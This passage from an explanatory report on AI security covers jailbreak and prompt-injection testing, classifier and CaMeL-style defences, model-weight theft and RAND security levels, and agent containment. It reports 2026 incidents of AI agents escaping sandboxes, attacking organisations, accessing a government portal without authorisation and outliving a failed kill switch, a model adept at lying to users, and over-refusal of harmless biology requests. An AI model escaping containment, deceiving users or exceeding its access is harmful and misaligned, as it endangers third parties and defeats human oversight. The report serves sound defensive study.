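The optimistic case is that proof can rule out flaws that patching would miss. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker's AI has a 10% chance of finding each one. If defenders find and fix 90, the attacker still has a 65% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A proof that the program has no flaws of that type reduces the chance to zero, however capable the attacker, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, which sells verification, makes a similar argument for replacing the cycle of patches with verified engineering.

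Defenders also have the source code and can look for flaws before releasing a program. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discuss using AI for a "great software rewrite". Several start-ups are working towards this. One is &Truth, whose founders include Clark Barrett, who helped show that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. According to Metz in *Cyber Defence*, &Truth hopes to verify in hours or days what used to take years. Metz adds that a verified application could still let hackers in, because its designers cannot anticipate everything people will do with it.

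Proofs currently cover very little, so attackers can target what they leave out, such as the app that uses a verified library, an insecure setting or an employee with a password.

Patches are slow to reach people, and publishing one can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI models make this comparison quickly. A company that updates its servers within hours may be safer than it was two years ago, but a hospital whose equipment gets one update a year is probably worse off, because a flaw with a published patch it hasn't installed can be more dangerous than one nobody knows about.

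Fixing flaws also takes money and staff. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, but many open-source libraries depend on a few volunteers, who now receive AI-written reports faster than they can read them. Access to the best models has also been uneven, with Glasswing reaching only about 150 organisations by June. Attackers may not need the best models. Flyingpenguin's brief says that a cheap open-weight model, at $0.11 per million tokens, could reproduce the flaw that Anthropic featured at Glasswing's launch. Reproducing a known flaw is much easier than discovering it, but that is often enough for an attacker who reads published patches.

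So far, AI has probably helped attackers of neglected software and defenders of software maintained by well-funded teams. Defenders have the most to gain from securing shared libraries, because one proof or repair can protect every product that uses the library. Anthropic and Google both chose such libraries, and Google published its specifications and proofs for others to build on. Someone still has to update the proofs as the code changes, and product makers have to ship the verified version.

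## Can AI systems be defended against hostile input?

Mail software with no bugs would still deliver a stranger's message to the email agent, and the model might then follow instructions in it. This kind of attack doesn't require a bug in any program, only text, which the system has to accept to be useful.

Hostile text reaches a model in two ways. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its safety rules, for example to obtain help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in text the model reads, such as an email. A jailbreaker can read every reply and try again from several accounts, whereas a stranger who writes to an email agent usually sees nothing of what it does.

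### Attackers who know the defence

Machine learning researchers took up adaptive attacks after many of their early defences failed. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Other researchers published dozens of defences, which they tested mostly against existing attacks. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and designed new attacks against them. Six failed completely and one partly. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 newer defences whose inventors had tried to run adaptive tests themselves, which suggests that people are not very good at attacking their own ideas.

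DARPA started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. It funded theory and new defences, but its most lasting product was probably a set of public tools. One of them, Armory, lets researchers test a defence against many attacks under a stated threat model. Certified robustness uses proofs to avoid the cycle of defence and attack, but no comparable proof exists for a chatbot's replies.

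Tests of language models still often use a fixed list of prompts, each tried once. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 models under single prompts and under longer conversations in which the attacker adapts to refusals. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models had the best single-prompt results, but 11% to 16% of the longer attacks on them succeeded. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but resisted the longer attacks best, with a success rate of about 8%. Single-prompt scores alone would therefore not have identified the model most resistant to a persistent attacker.

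Two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced different results. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks, here meaning attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. The non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented methods and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6 up to launch, according to the security vendor Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's documentation. The institute had far more access than an ordinary user and developed some of the attacks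 within hours. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks based on publicly documented methods, which is useful, but it did not resist experts working specifically on that model.

### Layers of defence against jailbreaks

AI companies combine several defences. In safety training, they reward the model for refusing dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, screen what users send and what the model writes. Staff and software review activity afterwards and restrict suspicious accounts. Companies also pay outsiders bug bounties to report jailbreaks before attackers use them.

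OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first three for its GPT-6 models, with stricter rules for accounts the company considers risky. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure reflects the model's training alone, before any classifier is applied.

Anthropic has published the most detail about classifiers. It writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but block instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate thousands of example conversations, then trains the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7%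 and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In a public bounty, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

This first version checked the user's messages and the model's answers separately, and testers found ways to make each look innocent by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates each answer together with the question. To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the cheaper classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes.

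Paid testers tried to break each version. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Running cost (joint classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 67 |
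| Joint classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100 |
| Joint classifier in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 19 |
| Two stages with internal probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | Under 3 |

The final version clearly costs less, but the gain in security is less certain because the counts of high-risk jailbreaks are so small. If the final version were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none.

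Nobody in the final round found a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that, with a lot of effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty had found some for the two-stage system. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

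### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute has also measured how much work a jailbreak takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to get reliable answers about biological misuse from the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours for the later one and had to invent a new attack. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

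This roughly 40-fold increase comes from a single pair of systems, in one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. For other kinds of request, or other companies' models, the same testers often succeeded quickly, and they found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and in a public competition capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. Resistance depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

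The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute later took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check how well the final version worked.

Seven hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a government or a well-funded criminal group, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. A company that hosts its own model can then block the published method, so speed of response matters as well as the initial strength of the safeguards. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this. The institute therefore describes safeguards as a way to gain time for governments and others to prepare for capabilities that will later become inexpensive and widely available.

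### The cost of false refusals

The final version of Anthropic's classifiers refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 jailbreak attempts in a day, and the classifier stops 99 of the attempts. It will also refuse 5,000 harmless requests, which make up 98% of all refusals. Reviewers looking for attackers have to check all the flagged accounts.

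A company can lower the risk of missing an attack by refusing more requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with a wide "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

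According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic chose to block almost all biology at launch so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their work. Legitimate requests are hard to tell from dangerous ones because some legitimate research looks like preparation for an attack. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against.

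Despite the wide margin, within days of the launch Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and in one case to show how to exploit a flaw. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts ordinary programming more often.

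Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models, including its own, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sensible, and the industry had no agreed way to settle such a dispute. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system that the Frontier Model Forum published in November 2026. The system scores a jailbreak on what it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. An earlier draft by Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

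### Why a filter is not a guarantee

Like a runtime monitor, a filter is vulnerable to repeated attacks. If it stops 99% of attacks and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Account monitoring helps because it limits the number of attempts. If the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success falls to 18%. With ten accounts, the chance rises back to 87%, so the company also has to make new accounts hard to get. Account monitoring does not protect against prompt injection in the same way, because a criminal can send one email to each of 200 people who use the same agent, and no single recipient will notice anything unusual.

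Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats a blocked request word for word will probably fail again, but one who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites a measured result from the *International AI Safety Report* that prompt injections succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7% chance of success.

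A second filter can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Two such filters, each stopping 99% of attempts, would together let through one in 10,000, so an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. But filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier caught partly different attacks, which is a good reason to use both, but nobody has shown that their errors are independent.

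### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The paper, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

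The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses statements of the form "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs the prompt *x*", where *n* is a large number. Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. The statement is therefore true of some forbidden prompts.

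Suppose that a checker could prove the statement for one of them. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one the checker accepts, and output the prompt. The program has to contain the checker, the search procedure and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. So when *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove such a statement, even when it is true.

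The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that can produce the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompt will get past any guardrail therefore does not follow from this step alone. Some finite guardrails do withstand every prompt, such as a filter that rejects everything or one that accepts only questions from a short approved list, but neither would be useful in a general chatbot. A complete theorem would need a condition on how useful the system must remain, which this one lacks.

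The practical claim is still very plausible, given that testers keep finding jailbreaks for every system. Real models limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite and checking them all is possible in principle, but Vassilev points out that the Earth does not have the resources to do it.

The proof also doesn't help attackers find a prompt that works, and it doesn't establish how rare such prompts are. NIST recommends that companies keep searching for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails continually, and plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make each new attack take more time and money than it is worth to the attacker. The institute's hours and FAR.AI's dollars are rough measurements of that time and money.

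Rules about actions are easier to prove than rules about prompts. Moon and Varshney could prove their rule about which files an agent may read because a file's location does not depend on what anyone's words mean.

### Why an agent may obey a stranger's email

When the owner asks the email agent to summarise the morning's mail, the model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, the security researcher Ariel Fogel explains that no reliable mechanism gives one part of this sequence authority over another. Developers can mark where an email begins and train the model to ignore any instructions inside it. A model trained this way will usually ignore them, but no software forces it to.

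Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Programs inserted a website visitor's text into a database command, and the database could run that text as part of the command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have such a solution, because language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, according to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

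People don't always find the line clear either. If a colleague writes "please send me the June figures", a good assistant may well send them. An agent that ignored all requests in emails would be safe from this attack but would fail to do much of what its owner wants.

Researchers have proposed many defences against hostile input that rely on training or filtering. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that when Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one, human testers got past all of them. Most well-known attacks on agents are still demonstrations by researchers, but criminals are experimenting too. In a study of public web pages, Google found 32% more malicious prompt injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

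Defenders can use the same weakness against an attacker's agent. The security company Tracebit planted decoy passwords in a simulated company network, along with a short text written to set off the safety rules of any AI model that read it. Attacking agents achieved at least one of their goals in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it. Tracebit has not yet tested models with their safety rules removed, which a serious attacker would probably prefer.

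### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If a model cannot reliably recognise hostile instructions, the alternative is to design the system so that obeying them does little harm. This applies the old principle of least privilege. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend software that blocks, at runtime, anything no rule allows. They also recommend filtering records by the user's permissions before the model receives them, so that hostile input cannot make the model reveal records the user is not allowed to see.

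Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak secrets to anyone who writes to it. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of them unless a person approves its actions. The email agent has all three by nature. Its owner could let it write drafts but not send them, which would remove the third but also much of the convenience. Fogel considers such rules helpful but warns that researchers have demonstrated attacks that need only two.

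Permissions alone are too coarse for the email agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send mail, an injected instruction can make it put confidential information into a message that looks normal. The software needs to track where the information came from as well as which tool the agent is using.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps that record. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a later version, describes the design. Suppose the owner writes, "Email my accountant the total on the latest invoice from Hill Plumbing."

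1. A planning model reads the owner's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the latest email from Hill Plumbing, extract the total, look up the accountant's address, and send the total there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. Only the interpreter can use the mailbox or any other tool.
3. When the program reaches the invoice, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model and asks for the total. This model has no tools and no way of passing instructions to the planner.
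4. The interpreter stores the answer with labels, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. The total came from an outside email. The accountant's address came from the owner's contacts.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy examines the action, the values and their labels, and either allows or denies it. The policy is also ordinary code.

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The instruction may take full control of the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step for forwarding the mailbox and the model cannot add one, so the model can only return the wrong total.

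Steps 1 to 3 follow an earlier proposal by Willison, but they are not enough by themselves. If the owner asks the agent to pay the invoice, the program may take the account number from the email. An attacker who cannot add a payment can still redirect this one. The labels address this by letting the policy refuse payment to any account number that came from an outside email.

CaMeL does not check whether the information is true. A false total would still reach the accountant, and an owner who asks for an email summary can still get a misleading one. Somebody also has to write the policies, which raises the same problems as writing any other specification.

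### Benchmark results and lost functions

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and office work, with instructions injected into the material the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the CaMeL defence stops nearly all the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

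The lost tasks tend to be requests whose steps depend on what the emails say. The planner cannot handle these because it has to write its program before anyone reads the emails. "Deal with whatever came in this morning" gives it almost nothing to plan from, yet many owners want an agent to do that job. When a policy blocks a useful action, the system can ask the owner to approve it, but frequent requests bring back approval fatigue.

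CaMeL also needs a model that can write correct programs. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most small enough to run on a personal computer. With some models, CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of cases. Three other defences rely on the agent's model to write its own security rules, and these rules let attacks through on at least 11 of the 15 models.

Nakayama's alternative, CapLite, derives its rules from the tools' descriptions instead of having the model write them. Before the agent reads any outside material, CapLite fixes the set of actions that change something. It then allows each action only if the owner's request states whom or what it affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 trials. The design is more reassuring than that count because injected text cannot add or redirect an action, however it is worded.

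The restriction is severe, though. A request to "Pay Hill Plumbing's invoice" would fail unless the owner also typed the amount. Under attack, agents with CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks, and agents with CaMeL completed 27.2%. Both figures are far below CaMeL's original 77%, probably largely because the models were much weaker. CapLite processed less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL, which makes it much cheaper to run.

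Other successors extend CaMeL. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a version by Peters-Gill and colleagues for groups of agents, where an injection that fools one agent can spread when that agent passes its work to another. No attack succeeded on their benchmark, but on a different one the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with separate safeguards. *CaMeLoT* addresses the complaint in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that Python programs are hard to analyse before they run. It adds temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events that can express an owner's rules, such as "no payment before approval".

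SC Media reported in mid-2026 that no mainstream agent product used CaMeL or Willison's two-model design, and that companies had abandoned pilot projects because tightly restricted agents were not useful enough. A business that processes thousands of similar invoices could probably accept the restrictions, because it knows the steps in advance and can write the policy once. The owner of a personal email agent wants it to handle unexpected situations, and no published design offers a comparable security guarantee for that kind of work.

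## Can developers stop theft of models and contain AI agents?

Classifiers, refusals and account monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. Somebody who steals the model weights can run the model on other computers without the classifiers, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer has no account to close, and cannot repair the stolen copy or take it back.

Running a stolen model is cheap compared with making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimates that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because they take up terabytes, while an engineer can memorize a model's design.

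Guarding a model's weights only delays the spread of its abilities, because other developers eventually release open-weight models with similar ones. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in 2025. The gap was smaller in later tests, but those did not cover the large advances that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

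### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include bribery, extortion, an armed break-in and a military takeover.

The experts estimated how likely five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance (RAND, 2024). Each class of attacker has a matching security level.

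| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
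| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight layers |

A company must also meet all the requirements of the lower levels, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, encryption does little if a second copy of the weights is on a badly protected server.

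The experts mostly agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND says only that a Level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

### Building Levels 3 and 5

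RAND has since developed more detailed plans for two of the levels. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from a standard US government catalogue, against 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND estimates that a company could phase in these controls within 6 to 12 months. In 2024 it also said that companies could adopt its most urgent measures within a year. None of those measures was in wide use at the time.

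RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a Level 5 building for running trained models. It has three main engineering features:

- Partitioning separates the parts of the system, so that an intruder who takes over the computers handling users' text does not thereby reach the weights.
- Data diodes are links that physically carry data in only one direction, for example an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder cannot use an incoming link to send anything out.
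- Formal verification covers the protocols by which the partitions communicate. These can be small and simple enough to prove.

The building still needs an outgoing link for the model's answers, and the capacity of that link limits how fast a thief could send out the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the link carries 100 kilobytes a second, enough for about 25,000 tokens of text each second. A thief using the entire link would need about 230 days, which gives the owner time to notice. A popular chatbot might need a thousand times that capacity, and the theft would then take less than six hours. This may be one reason the experts in 2024 disagreed about limits on outgoing capacity, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

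In 2024 RAND wrote that Level 5 was "currently not possible". Its 2026 report says companies can build these data centres today with proven technology. The two statements can both be true because the new design removes much of the difficulty by limiting connections, keeping software fixed and giving few people physical access. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, which suggests the design is untested.

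### What level have developers reached?

Developers' public commitments are hard to match to RAND's levels. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted its own standard, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It was meant to protect weights from criminals and other non-state attackers, but not from sophisticated insiders, whom RAND includes at Level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect a model as it becomes more dangerous, which is different from claiming to have reached a level.

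There is little outside evidence. In a later report on protecting research secrets, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which is too tentative to count as a finding. In *Security*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept model weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allows this does not meet Level 2, even if it has other security measures in place.

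### Confidential computing

Companies routinely encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network. But the data must be unencrypted in memory while an ordinary processor works on it, and an administrator, or an attacker who controls the operating system, may be able to copy it then.

Confidential computing protects data during this step. The processor isolates one program in an area often called an enclave and encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can read only the encrypted data. The chip also sends the owner of the weights a signed measurement of the program in the enclave. If someone has altered the program, the measurement changes and the owner withholds the key that decrypts the weights.

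A design paper by Anthropic and the security company Irregular applies confidential computing to AI services, where it can protect users' conversations, the model weights or both. RAND requires it from Level 4 upwards when available, and the 2024 experts overwhelmingly agreed it was a good next step, though they did not yet consider it ready for production. It also did well in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues. These endorsements are not fully independent, because Lahav of Irregular helped write both the RAND report and the ranking.

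Confidential computing hardware has known weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected systems on Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server, and the chip makers do not promise to stop such attacks. A company that uses confidential computing to protect against a dishonest technician therefore still needs guards, locked racks and inspections. Information can also leak through timing, which is why RAND's Level 5 requires every request to a model to take the same time.

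An enclave cannot protect the weights if the approved program has a flaw that reveals them. It also does not stop customers from training an imitation on the model's answers. It does not restrain an agent either, because it protects the program inside from the rest of the computer, and containment means protecting the computer from the agent.

### Keeping an agent inside

A sandbox limits what the program inside it can reach. A container, one common kind, gives the program its own files but shares the host computer's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller layer of software separates it from the host. It is usually safer than a container but takes longer to start and uses more memory.

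Restricting an agent's credentials and network access limits the damage if the sandbox fails. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payroll program. The agent needs a copy of the code and some invented salary data, but not the real payroll database, so the company should keep the database password where the agent can't find it. The agent's permission to submit changes can cover only this program and expire after a few hours. The network can refuse every connection except one to an internal library of approved software. An agent that got out of the sandbox would then have no useful password and could connect to almost nothing.

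These measures all predate language models, and engineers mostly designed them for malicious programs with fixed instructions or for people who could be dismissed or prosecuted. An agent, however, can look for weaknesses as it works. In RAND's terms it is an insider, because the company has given it access and credentials. Many Level 3 measures, such as requiring two people to authorise a sensitive action, therefore suit agents as well.

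### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, in which its models left a test environment. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the Claude incident to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, which gave Claude a real internet connection when it should have been in a simulation.

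OpenAI's models got past barriers, so OpenAI needed stronger ones. In Anthropic's case, a barrier was missing. Anthropic might have caught this with a simple check before each test, which would try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and cancel the test if the attempt succeeded.

More disclosures followed in September, when Google and Meta confirmed containment failures. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that on September 23 Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI then disclosed incidents involving US federal agencies. In a separate case, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Axios said OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That count includes any behaviour outside what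 independent evaluators considered acceptable, so many of the incidents may be much milder than a hack.

In Fladgate's account, developers responded mostly through release decisions and coordination with competitors rather than through isolation. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was adept at lying to users in tests. Its head of safety systems said the company had to balance persistence at a task against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic began negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercially available models, but not those still in internal testing. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the improvement of AI. But Anthropic declined to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release.

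European regulators have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but have not penalized them. In October, the European Commission's AI Office requested information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026)).

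*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts some research, and the agents were being tested. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during that research. If the exemption applies, the Act barely covers the testing stage, when the best-known escapes happened.

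California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September meant to advance a kill switch for rogue models. The September failure suggests that testing such a switch regularly would matter as much as having one. The UK government plans to bring data centres under its cybersecurity rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Australian public learned of the June incident about three months later.

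### An attack on a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On December 1, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that both models had solved it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

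Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

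Several conditions made the test easier for the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders. One of Windows' built-in defences was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no passwords. The test therefore shows what these models can do once they have access to internal systems, but gives little evidence about whether they could gain that access themselves.

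Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is somewhat more reassuring. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones, and it was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection.

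The result makes RAND's 2024 estimates look optimistic, as RAND warned might happen. RAND defined its five classes of attacker on the assumption that skill is scarce and expensive. An amateur with an unrestricted model like GPT-6.2 Astra would have some of the skill of a much better-funded group, so a Level 2 company may now be more exposed than the definition of that level suggests. Public versions of the model have safeguards, but a thief with the weights could run it much as the institute did.

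Mistakes in setting up isolation also look hard to avoid, because Irregular and the institute, both specialists, each misconfigured a test network in 2026. The institute ran its tests with the internet disconnected, so its mistake affected only the simulation.

### What isolation costs

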